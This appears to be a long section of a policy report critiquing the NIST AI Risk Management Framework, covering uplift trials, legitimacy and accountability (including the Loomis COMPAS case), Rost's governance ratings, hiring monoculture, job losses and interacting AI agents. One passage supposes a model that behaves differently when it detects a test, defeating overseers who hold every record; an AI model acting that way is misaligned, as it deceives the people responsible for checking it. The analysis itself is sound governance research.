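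Near-misses partly solve the problem of the quiet decade, because they are more common than disasters. If one near-miss in 500 turned into a serious incident, a developer with 100 near-misses a year could expect a serious incident about every five years, but would have evidence of the problem within months. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, and a developer that does not look for near-misses will record very few. Incident response also helps less if nobody can contain the first serious failure.

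### How much AI helps an attacker

Many capability thresholds depend on uplift, the difference that AI makes to what a person can do. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about how to measure it. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign some people to work with an AI model and others without it, then compare the results. Paskov and colleagues note that developers and governments increasingly use such studies in decisions about safety and deployment.

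These trials are much closer to the real question than a written exam for the model, but they need many participants when success is rare. If AI help raised novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks, which is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

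The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice. A common explanation had been that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could give them. If bad advice was also to blame, better models could remove part of the obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. A developer that relied on the original result to judge its newest model could therefore be badly mistaken.

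NIST is trying to standardise this kind of research, which would make developers' results easier to compare. On 24 November it released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February.

### Whether profiles can close the gap

Defenders of the AI RMF can reply that this calls for better profiles rather than a new framework. The Berkeley researchers, who are among the framework's best-informed critics on catastrophic risk, were able to fit their additions into its existing structure.

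This reply is largely right about method. The Berkeley profile gives a developer a list of warning signs, a way to deal with risks it cannot measure, and a series of points at which to decide whether to continue. Nothing in version 1.0 prevents the developer from writing capability thresholds into Map 1.5 and testing them with uplift trials under Measure.

Official profiles have been slow to appear, however. The Generative AI Profile took 18 months, and the novices' trial shows how much can change in that time. A whole new framework would probably take even longer, so the delay is a reason to update profiles more often or to rely on outside groups such as Berkeley's.

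Profiles still leave the limit for the developer to choose, but a new framework would have the same weakness if it were also voluntary.

A profile also can't easily address risk that builds up across an industry, because each organisation applies it to its own systems. If every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, each can document a small marginal risk and approve the release. Someone would need a fixed baseline and access to every developer's results to notice that the total risk had risen sevenfold.

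## The case that governing AI also requires legitimacy and limits on power

Better methods and binding limits would reduce the harm from AI systems, but some critics are more concerned with a wrong that can remain even when a system does no measurable harm.

Suppose an official in a town's education office quietly lets a software company decide which school each child attends. The company's model shortens journeys, protects families' data, treats every neighbourhood alike and makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. An auditor would find nothing to correct, but parents could still object that the official had no right to hand over the decision and that they have no way to take it back.

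NIST's seven characteristics mostly describe a system and how an organisation looks after it. Legitimacy concerns the relationship between the people who decide to use the system and those who have to live with the results.

### Knowledge and authority

Knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone a right to command them. A dietitian who knows exactly what her patient should eat still has no right to lock his kitchen. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". The company's best defence, that it does the job better than anyone else, makes this mistake.

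Rost also describes Joseph Raz's less strict view, that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Parents already want a suitable school nearby, so a company that finds one more reliably than they could might have some claim to their obedience, even if they don't understand its model. But Raz applies the argument only where people can judge the model's record for themselves, and a parent who sees only one child's result can't do that.

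John Rawls set a more demanding standard than Raz. He held that those who exercise political power must be able to justify it with reasons open to every citizen. Rawls could not accept a system that nobody can explain, even if it worked very well, whereas Raz could accept it if it had a long record that people could check.

### Power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit, another political philosopher, starts from freedom, which, in Rost's summary, he defines as non-domination. On this definition, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that other person never does.

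A landlord who can evict a tenant at will still dominates her in this sense, even if he is kind and never does it. She will think twice before complaining about the heating. A court that evicts her after a fair hearing interferes with her life far more, but it does not dominate her, because she can answer the case against her and appeal.

A bank whose model treats applicants well still has the same kind of power as the landlord if it can change the rules tomorrow and nobody can make it reconsider. Good figures on approvals and errors would not reveal this. A risk manager could add the chance that the bank will abuse its power, but that captures only part of the problem, because the tenant avoids complaining about the heating even if the landlord always stays kind.

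The argument has limits. Nobody needs a theory of legitimate authority to govern a spam filter, and a bank is legally free to choose its customers. An applicant refused by one bank can also try another. If five banks each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing her, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 100,000. That chance rises to 1 in 10 if all five buy the same model and it makes the same mistake at every bank. Pettit's concern is therefore strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, as in a court or a welfare office, or where a whole industry relies on one supplier.

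### Three parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses this division to test AI governance. Under this test, outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able both to make it justify its conduct and to impose consequences.

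A bank that publishes its 15-point gap between neighbourhoods provides information. There is debate if a regulator can summon the bank's executives to defend the gap, and judgment if the regulator can also make the bank reopen the refusals. Many transparency policies provide only information, without giving anyone the power to demand an explanation or a remedy.

Even full accountability may not meet Pettit's standard of non-domination, which requires that the people affected by a decision have a practical way to challenge it themselves. A regulator could question and fine the bank every year without ever hearing from a refused applicant.

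### Eric Loomis and the secret score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant with past offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

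The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking the information behind his sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal. The court reasoned that he could verify the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

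Loomis could therefore check the program's inputs and see his score, but not how the program calculated it. The report listed 12 arrests. If the true number had been 10, he could have corrected it, but he could not have shown whether the correction should lower his score. His expert witness added that judges did not know which population the program had compared him with.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to send someone to prison, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Any report with COMPAS scores must also include warnings to the judge that the developer has kept the weighting secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too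 high, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.

An organisation that followed the AI RMF conscientiously might have dealt with three of these problems, since Measure 2.5 covers validity, Measure 2.11 covers bias and Measure 2.4 covers monitoring. Secrecy is harder to address through the framework. Under Measure 2.8, an organisation examines and documents risks to transparency and accountability, so Northpointe could have documented its secrecy without ending it.

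By Bovens's test, Loomis had part of the information. There was little debate because the company was not a party to the case and never had to defend its weights. The court exercised some judgment by setting conditions for later cases, but Loomis got no new sentencing hearing.

A judge's intuition about who is dangerous is hardly easier to inspect than a trade secret, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin worried about decisions that rest on intuition. But Wisconsin judges have to explain their reasoning, and a higher court can overturn a sentence if they don't. COMPAS added a step to sentencing that nobody had to explain.

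The quality of COMPAS was also in doubt, so the case does not test the argument about authority alone. Rost cites research by Dressel and Farid, who found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. Loomis would have had the same complaint about secrecy even if the program had been excellent, though his complaint about accuracy would have been weaker.

### Rost's six questions

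Rost turns these ideas into a test with six dimensions, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. Corrigibility is whether someone outside can correct or stop the system. Subsidiarity is whether decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them effectively, with room for self-government. Institutional resilience is whether the arrangement keeps working when one part fails.

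Rost rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on one question for each dimension, giving 36 ratings. The arrangements are ordered by the systems they oversee, from those that overseers can easily understand to those that may exceed overseers' abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear inspections are included only as an analogy, because people often propose them as a model for AI.

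| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
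| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

Medical devices do best because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device reaches patients and can order changes and recalls. A manufacturer can also agree with the agency in advance on which later changes to a device are acceptable, and any other change triggers a new review. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it tests frontier models but cannot block a release. The frontier developers wrote their own commitments, judged their own compliance and could revise the commitments without anyone else's approval. Rost notes that when Anthropic changed its safety policy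 in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification.

Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements, and legitimacy in four. Rost concludes that these two are strained most consistently, whereas good institutional design can improve corrigibility and resilience. This may be because a regulator can switch off a system it does not understand, but people cannot accept reasons they cannot follow or contest a decision they do not understand.

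The evidence for this pattern is thin. Accountability, corrigibility and resilience are each strained or failing in three arrangements, so changing a single rating would erase legitimacy's lead over them. One person devised the test and gave all the ratings. Rost lists three of the 36 ratings as borderline in an appendix and concedes elsewhere that the developers' "strained" rating for corrigibility could reasonably be "failing". In this sample, the most capable systems also have the newest and loosest rules, so the results cannot separate the difficulty of the technology from the weakness of the institutions. Rost offers the results as hypotheses and asks for independent raters.

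Rost's account of when openness helps is more useful because it depends less on the scores. Disclosure would have largely solved the problem with COMPAS, because any trained statistician could have assessed the formula. It helps much less if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because an overseer with every record may still not know what the model will do in use. It also helps little when one company sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because there is no outside overseer to act on what the company discloses.

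### The same questions for the AI RMF

The ratings below apply Rost's scale to the wording of NIST's subcategories. They assume an organisation that uses the AI RMF and is subject to no other rules. Rost did not rate the framework, and another reader could dispute these ratings.

| Dimension | What NIST provides | What is missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The organisation documents the system's purposes and likely effects (Map 1.1) | A duty to give its reasons to the public | Strained |
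| Accountability | Executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions" (Govern 2.3) | An outside body that can question or penalise the executives | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system (Manage 2.4) | Anyone outside with the power to use them | Strained |
| Non-domination | Processes for people to "appeal system outcomes" (Measure 3.3) | An appeal to someone other than the organisation | Strained |
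| Subsidiarity | Each organisation decides about its own systems | Any decision that belongs to the affected community | Strained |
| Resilience | Plans for failures in high-risk outside systems (Govern 6.2) | A substitute if the organisation abandons the framework | Strained |

The framework fails most clearly on accountability. On Rost's scale, an arrangement fails if it lacks either a competent forum or consequences, and the framework has neither. Its rating on non-domination is more doubtful, and "failing" would be defensible because an organisation can close its own appeals process or never open one.

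Manage 1.1, the NIST framework's subcategory on whether a project should go ahead, begins "A determination is made" and does not specify who makes it. In practice, the organisation will.

The ratings would change if the framework operated under a law. Colorado's attorney general can enforce an applicant's right to an explanation and human reconsideration from January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays this. The bank would then answer to an outside body and face consequences, even with no change to the NIST framework.

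### What the ACLU asked for

NIST heard much of this before it finished version 1.0. In September 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for constitutional rights, commented on the second draft, which gave affected people a "consultative role". The ACLU's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) urged NIST to treat them as key decision-makers, with a say over matters such as which risks an organisation measures.

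The final text moved in the opposite direction on at least one point. The draft of Measure 1.3, as the ACLU quoted it, had organisations consult affected communities "in support of assessments". Version 1.0 adds that they do so as necessary under their own risk tolerance.

The ACLU also argued that an explanation is of little use to someone who can do nothing with it. It wanted NIST to pair explanations with four protections:

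- a way to opt out of data collection or automated evaluation without penalty
- a way to correct inaccurate information
- a way to contest a decision, or the use of the system altogether
- a remedy for people whom the system has harmed

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework provides for appeals, but none of its 72 subcategories mentions opting out or correcting a person's data. If a loan applicant's file lists someone else's debt, an appeal might reverse one refusal, whereas a right to correction would remove the debt before the next application.

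The ACLU also asked for more guidance on when not to build a system. Suppose a welfare office expects fraud-detection software to save $10 million over five years. If the software costs $4 million to build and $1 million a year to audit, and the office has to pay $3 million to people it wrongly cut off, the total cost is $12 million and the office is better off without it. The ACLU wanted organisations to treat deciding not to build as routine, to publish in advance the conditions under which they would withdraw a system, and to consider declaring uses they would refuse even if the law allowed them. NIST's framework mentions alternatives without AI in Manage 2.1, but has no equivalent to these public commitments.

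Choosing what to build is an exercise of power. The ACLU pointed out that many police departments had bought software to predict street crime, but that nothing comparable existed for white-collar crime. Even thorough testing of the street-crime software would not lead anyone to ask why only some offenders' neighbourhoods were under scrutiny.

The ACLU doubted that companies would ask such questions unprompted. It said it was unrealistic to expect a company that had invested in a product to give up the profit because of voluntary guidance. This objection is weaker for a welfare office, which has no shareholders, although its managers may still be reluctant to admit that they wasted $4 million.

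### A duty that nobody can invoke

A government can put a protection in writing without providing it in practice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) is named after two Sanskrit terms that the economist Amartya Sen uses for formal institutions (*niti*) and what they deliver to people (*nyaya*). It proposes four questions for any AI law, policy or plan: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who has authority to correct the decision.

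Answers to the first pair of questions help a government see its own systems, but only answers to the second pair give the affected person something to use. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish a duty on an agency, which its superiors enforce, from a right that a person can invoke.

They tried the questions in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but its policy expressly creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to tell a benefits claimant that AI played a part in her case, she cannot use the policy to force it to tell her. She can still appeal as usual, but she has little reason to question the software's role if she doesn't know about it.

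The state's plan of July 2026 recommends more, including a feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027, but these are still only recommendations. The authors give a mostly practical explanation. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but creating a right that people can enforce usually takes a legislature, money and staff. One council member told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

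Protections that rest on executive policy are also easy to remove. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

Gaikwad and colleagues propose that drafters name the statute, rule or contract that will enforce each promise, and turn duties into rights where the harm warrants it. Such rights can be enforced in different ways. Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's new law, and individuals cannot sue under it, while a bill pending in North Carolina would let victims of deepfakes sue. A right to sue gives people more control, but only if they can afford a lawyer.

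The authors also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which published inventories and plans win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim that it has happened. They did not interview the residents who live with these systems, so their study shows which remedies exist on paper but not how well they work. The same danger could arise with the AI RMF if a company's well-kept records persuaded legislators that applicants already had enough protection.

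### Uses to exclude before comparing scores

A right to correction helps after a decision, but another proposal would keep some systems out of use. Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that accurate predictions do not justify giving a system authority, and proposes a two-stage assessment. An organisation would first exclude any use that seriously infringes basic rights, breaks the law, clearly discriminates or offers no independent route to correction. It would then compare the remaining uses on factors such as performance, errors and cost.

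A hypothetical choice between two loan models shows that the order matters. Each model gets a score out of 100, with accuracy weighted at 40 per cent, speed at 40 per cent and recourse at 20 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | Speed | Recourse | Weighted score | Result under Ahn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 0, with no independent appeal | 76 | Excluded |
| B | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | Eligible |

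A simple weighted score favours model A, because its speed and accuracy make up for the missing appeal. Ahn's rule does not allow that trade-off. It also prevents an organisation from marking a condition as met when it lacks the evidence to tell.

Ahn presents the scheme as an addition to the AI RMF. The bank could keep NIST's four functions and add evidence to them, such as an assessment of effects on rights, a list of prohibited uses, and records of objections and corrections. The main change would be that management, which NIST allows to weigh one characteristic against another, could not trade off a few of the conditions.

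The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. It also depends on someone drawing up the list of exclusions. Ahn says the list should follow from the field and the applicable law, which works for a bank in a well-regulated market. But a company in a new field would largely be writing its own list, and could choose to prohibit very little.

### Accountability and engagement in the existing text

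Defenders of the framework can object that it already addresses these concerns, since accountability is one of its seven characteristics. In a slide presentation, NIST describes the framework as "rights-preserving". Map 5.2 calls for staff and procedures to support regular engagement with outsiders, and Manage 4.3 calls for the organisation to tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

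The NIST framework covers more than software, and a bank that did everything in it would treat its applicants much better than one that did none of it. But the framework mostly gives people a chance to be heard. Under Govern 5.2, the organisation chooses who assesses outside comments before developers act on them. If 400 residents objected to the bank's loan model, the bank could record every objection, reject them all for stated reasons and still have followed Govern 5.2.

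This kind of engagement can improve the bank's decisions, since residents may know things the bank does not, but it does not limit the bank's power to decide.

### The proper business of legislatures

A stronger objection is that NIST should not address legitimacy. It is an agency of unelected specialists, and Congress asked it for voluntary guidance. If it gave neighbourhoods a veto over loan models, citizens could fairly question its authority to do so. Presidents can also change the framework's text, so rights that depended on it would be insecure. On this view, legislatures should decide who may use AI for what, and a risk framework should help organisations carry out the permitted uses carefully.

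Most of this is right, and it supports the critics' main claim. If legislatures have to supply the authority and the remedies, the framework alone is not enough to govern AI.

The division of labour also works only if legislatures do their share, and they sometimes leave part of it to standards bodies. The EU's AI Act, approved by an elected parliament, has the strongest democratic authorisation of Rost's six cases, yet Rost rates its legitimacy as strained. One reason is that unelected European standards bodies decide part of what the Act means when they translate ideas such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications.

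NIST could make such gaps easier to see without trying to fill them. Under Map 1.1, an organisation already records a system's purpose, its users and the laws that apply. NIST could also ask it to record who authorised the use and who outside the organisation can end it. A bank might cite its licence and its regulator. The school company would have to name an official who had no right to agree, and could name no outsider able to end the use.

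## The case that society-wide effects escape the framework

Even if every organisation had proper authority for its use of AI and managed its own system well, the combined result could be something nobody chose. Some critics see this as the main weakness of the AI RMF. An organisation uses the framework to assess its own systems, but an effect such as mass unemployment would come from thousands of systems at once.

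NIST accepts much of the premise. In an appendix to the framework, it writes that AI risks "can be bigger than an enterprise, span organizations, and lead to societal impacts". NIST's *Map*, the online companion to the framework's Map function, warns that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm". Critics object that an organisation can take both warnings seriously and still have no way of seeing the total effect on society.

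### One hiring model, many employers

Banks that share a loan model can all wrongly refuse the same applicant, and a shared model can have a similar effect in hiring. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer uses software to choose 30 per cent for interview. If the employers used ten models whose decisions were unrelated, about 28 people would get no interview (0.7 to the power of ten is about 2.8 per cent). If all ten used one model with the same settings, it would pick the same 300 people every time, and the other 700 would get no interview.

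In both cases, each employer's records could show 300 interviews, 700 rejections and the same accuracy and fairness results. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the pattern outcome homogenisation. NIST's Generative AI Profile uses a related term, algorithmic monoculture, for the repeated use of one model in important decisions such as hiring and lending.

The real difference would be smaller than 28 against 700, because even separate models tend to make the same decision about some people, such as those without a required licence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring models from pymetrics, partly accounts for this. It compares how often one applicant is rejected by all of several firms with how often randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, are all rejected. If three firms each rejected half their applicants, the randomly chosen applicants would all be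 rejected 12.5 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of real applicants were rejected by all three, the extra 7.5 percentage points would come from the models' tendency to reject the same people, whether through a shared mistake or correctly.

The study found that total monoculture occurred but had limited effects in its data, because very few people applied to different employers that used the same model. This is reassuring, but the data covers only one vendor. The study identified shared models by ID number, so it may have missed cases where one model had two IDs.

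Other vendors may have a wider reach. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies, used the same résumé-screening service. A mistake in such a service could spread to many employers, but a vendor can adjust its service for each customer, so these figures don't measure how often that has happened.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the good objection that sharing a model may not change how many people end up without work. Suppose ten employers have one vacancy each and twelve people apply. With a shared model, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the best of those left, and so on until ten people have jobs and two do not. Ten people would also get jobs if each employer used a different model. The first example gave a different result because its employers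 interviewed only the top 30 per cent, whereas these employers go down the list until they fill the post.

A shared model changes who misses out. If it wrongly marks people down for time off work through illness, they will be near the bottom of every employer's list, this year and next. If employers use ten different models, one employer can cheaply hire a good candidate whom another has wrongly turned down.

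An employer that followed the AI RMF might discover this fault under Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias. But it sees only its own decisions, so it couldn't count the people whom all ten employers had rejected. It could switch to a less common model to add variety, but if that model were less accurate, the employer would make worse hiring decisions while most of the benefit went to people it never hired. The ten employers could agree to use different models, but competitors who make agreements about hiring risk breaking competition law.

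### What NIST offers on four wider effects

The same difficulty arises with jobs, economic power, democracy and human skill. The table draws on version 1.0 and the Generative AI Profile.

| Effect | What NIST mentions | What one organisation can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs and income | Harm to economic opportunity, and effects on labour markets | Record the effects on its staff (Map 1.1) and the non-monetary costs of errors or of how the system works (Map 3.2) | Learn how many other employers are cutting the same jobs |
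| Concentration of economic power | Dependence on outside suppliers | Plan for a supplier's failure (Govern 6.2) | Keep rival suppliers in business |
| Damage to democratic institutions | Threats to civil liberties, and loss of trust in public institutions | Document the effects on society (Govern 4.2) and report errors (Manage 4.3) | Limit the combined output of everyone's tools |
| Loss of skill and independent judgement | Over-reliance on AI | Check that operators are proficient (Map 3.4) and define human oversight (Map 3.5) | Maintain a whole profession's supply of skilled people |

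In the profile, NIST gives labour markets and algorithmic monocultures as examples of risks at the "ecosystem level", beyond any one organisation. But job losses are not among the twelve risks it then defines. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the twelve, with only privacy, the environment and intellectual property listed under ecosystem and societal risks.

### Jobs and income

Suppose 1,000 companies in a region each use AI to cut 20 of their 500 jobs. Each company could reasonably write, under Map 1.1, that the 20 people it lets go should find similar work nearby. That forecast would be right if only one company were making cuts, but with all of them doing so, 20,000 people would be looking for similar work when hardly anyone is hiring. At $50,000 each, these workers would also lose $1 billion a year in wages, some of which they used to spend at the same 1,000 companies.

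Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, argues that this kind of harm escapes existing frameworks for three reasons. It emerges from many deployments that each comply with the rules, it can worsen suddenly past some threshold, and it is hard to reverse because people lose skills once they leave an occupation. The first reason is sound, as the example shows. The threshold is more speculative, and Kandasamy's projections use one chosen for illustration.

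US employers blamed AI for 4,247 layoffs in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025, according to Kandasamy. In March 2026, employers cited AI more than any other reason, for about one in four of the 60,620 job cuts they announced. These figures depend on what employers say, and a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI. They also leave out the jobs AI has created and the vacancies employers never advertised because of it. Kandasamy accepts that layoffs attributed to AI are still only a fraction of all job losses.

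Kandasamy also points out that productivity in high-income countries rose 29 per cent between 1999 and 2024 while real wages rose 15 per cent. Most of that period came before today's AI, so AI cannot be the main cause of the gap, though it could widen it.

### Economic power

Few organisations can afford to build their own models, which is one reason many use the same ones. Suppose 50 banks each compare five vendors of loan models and choose the best. The winner gains customers and data, which help it improve its product and attract more customers, until the other four vendors close. Every bank made a sound choice and documented it. But the second vendor named in each bank's contingency plan under Govern 6.2 no longer exists, and the survivor can raise its prices.

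NIST treats the supplier mainly as a source of risk to the buyer. The framework has no subcategory on what happens to a market when every buyer makes the same sensible choice.

Governments can become dependent on AI companies too. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) warn in *The Last Vote* that a state that builds its public services on a few companies' models may hand those companies important decisions and have no way to hold them to account. A welfare office can assess whether its own supplier is reliable, but it cannot judge how much of the state should rely on that supplier.

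### Democratic institutions

Sahoo and Chhawacharia identify seven risks to democracy: concentrated power, exclusion from public life, surveillance, electoral misinformation, deliberate manipulation, the loss of civic participation, and a general fragility that could let failures spread between institutions. They sort the risks but do not measure how much damage AI has done.

Some of this damage would not require false information. Suppose 2,000 companies sell tools that help people write to their legislators, and each tool produces 50 honest, accurate letters about one bill. A committee with five staff, who can each read 200 letters a day, would need 100 working days to read all 100,000. It would probably stop reading them, and letters written without AI would go unread too. No company would find a fault by testing its own tool, and a company that limited its users to fewer letters would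 barely reduce the total.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose giving the public more power as the risk rises, from consultation on minor uses, to citizens' panels, to shared control with a veto over the most dangerous uses. The final phase of their plan would begin after six years. They concede that the plan assumes institutions will be willing to share power, which is a large assumption.

### Skill and independent judgement

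The AI RMF is more useful here, because much of the problem arises inside a single organisation. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and suggests collecting data on how often and why people overrule a system. If a bank's loan officers overruled the model in 2 per cent of cases last year and 0.1 per cent this year, the bank should find out whether the model has improved or the officers have stopped checking.

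A profession can lose its skills even if each employer watches for this. Loan officers learn on simple applications, which are the first ones a bank gives to software. Suppose training an officer without simple applications costs $60,000, half of those who finish leave for other banks, and a bank can recruit a trained officer from a rival for $20,000. A bank that trains its own officers then pays $120,000 for each one it keeps. Every bank has a reason to leave the training to others, and if they all do, hardly anyone will be able to judge a difficult application in 20 years.

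Losing skilled staff would weaken the framework's own safeguards. Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should be able to switch off a system that goes wrong, but a bank with no capable loan officers would have to stop lending until it had repaired its lending model.

### What two surveys of AI frameworks found

Two studies from 2026 compare the coverage of the AI RMF with that of other frameworks. Kandasamy's covers 32 laws, standards and company policies on six dimensions:

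- whether the instrument is binding
- how it classifies risks
- whether it sets thresholds for computing power
- how precisely it specifies human oversight
- how anyone enforces it
- whether it covers economic displacement

None of the 32 sets a measurable, enforceable limit on harm to the economy as a whole. That finding is plausible, but it shows less than Kandasamy suggests. Car safety standards don't limit job losses among carriage drivers either, and few people would call them defective for it. Whether the missing limit is a gap depends on whether other laws limit such harm.

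Kandasamy also proposes a remedy, a single score that multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. In one of the paper's simulations, software agents learned to raise the score by automating heavily. Wellbeing rose to more than double its starting level because people had more free time, while agency fell to around 0.7 because wages dropped below a living wage. With stability at about 1, the score was roughly 1.5, still above the minimum of 1. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The result suggests that a single score may not be enough to cover what NIST's framework leaves out.

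In the other study, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, scored seven instruments, including the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. These are the averages for all seven, not NIST's own marks:

| Dimension | Meaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Procedures for finding and handling risks | 0.85 |
| Bias | Detection of unfair treatment | 0.82 |
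| Transparency | Information about the system | 0.78 |
| Embodiment | Attention to AI's physical infrastructure and its ecological costs | 0.10 |
| Relational ethics | Duties that arise from a long relationship between a person and an AI system | 0.08 |
| Moral patiency | Whether an AI system is itself owed moral consideration | 0.05 |

Two researchers read each text separately. They gave a text 0 if it ignored a subject, 0.5 if it acknowledged the subject without requiring anything, and 1 if it contained specific requirements, definitions or procedures. They agreed on whether a subject was present in 91 per cent of 35 comparisons.

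Those 35 comparisons scored seven instruments on five criteria, all of which concern the paper's new subjects, such as emotional design and duties beyond product safety. None concerns bias, transparency or risk management, so it is unclear how the researchers arrived at the three high scores. The score for embodiment also looks too low. Measure 2.12 of the AI RMF calls for an assessment of environmental impact, which seems to merit a 1 under the paper's rules. That would bring the average to 0.14 even if the other six instruments scored 0.

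The overall result depends largely on which dimensions are chosen. The six averages in the table have a mean of 0.45. If safety and security had replaced relational ethics and moral patiency, and the instruments had scored 0.8 on each, the mean would have been 0.69 without any change to the documents. A low score for moral patiency is also a poor indication of whether a framework protects people. Pasandi and Pasandi do not claim that today's systems are conscious.

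Their case for relational ethics is better. In February 2023 the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its romantic features without warning after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Users described grief, and the share of posts about mental health on their online forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. Tests of the chatbot's individual replies would not have predicted this harm, because it came from months of attachment followed by a sudden change. NIST has since begun to address such harm by including emotional entanglement in the Generative AI Profile.

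The MIT AI Risk Repository comes closer than either study to a neutral list of what a framework should cover. It is a public database that sorts risks from many earlier lists into seven domains, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia based their own seven risks on its structure. The matches below are approximate.

| Domain in the repository | Closest part of NIST's guidance |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Measure 2.11, and the profile on hateful content |
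| Privacy and security | Measure 2.10 and Measure 2.7 |
| Misinformation | The profile on information integrity |
| Malicious actors and misuse | The profile on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction | Map 3.4, Map 3.5, and the profile on over-reliance |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Measure 2.12 for the environment, but no subcategory on jobs or market power |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Measure 2.5 and Measure 2.6 |

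By this comparison, NIST covers most of the field, and its clearest gap is in the socioeconomic domain. But the repository reflects what researchers have written about, so a risk's inclusion does not show that it is likely or serious.

### Large populations of AI agents

Effects can also build up between AI systems that interact directly. Suppose one bookseller's agent prices a rare book 30 per cent above its rival's copy, and the rival's agent prices its own copy 1 per cent below the first. Each rule makes sense alone and would pass a test against a fixed price. Together they raise the price by almost 29 per cent a round, so a $20 book costs about $250 after ten rounds.

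In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) considers the AI RMF and similar frameworks broadly adequate for agents that one company designs and supervises, but not for agents that meet on the open internet. The main example is OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and about 90,000 were active when researchers studied it. The active agents alone could form more than 4 billion pairs, so nobody could test every combination in advance.

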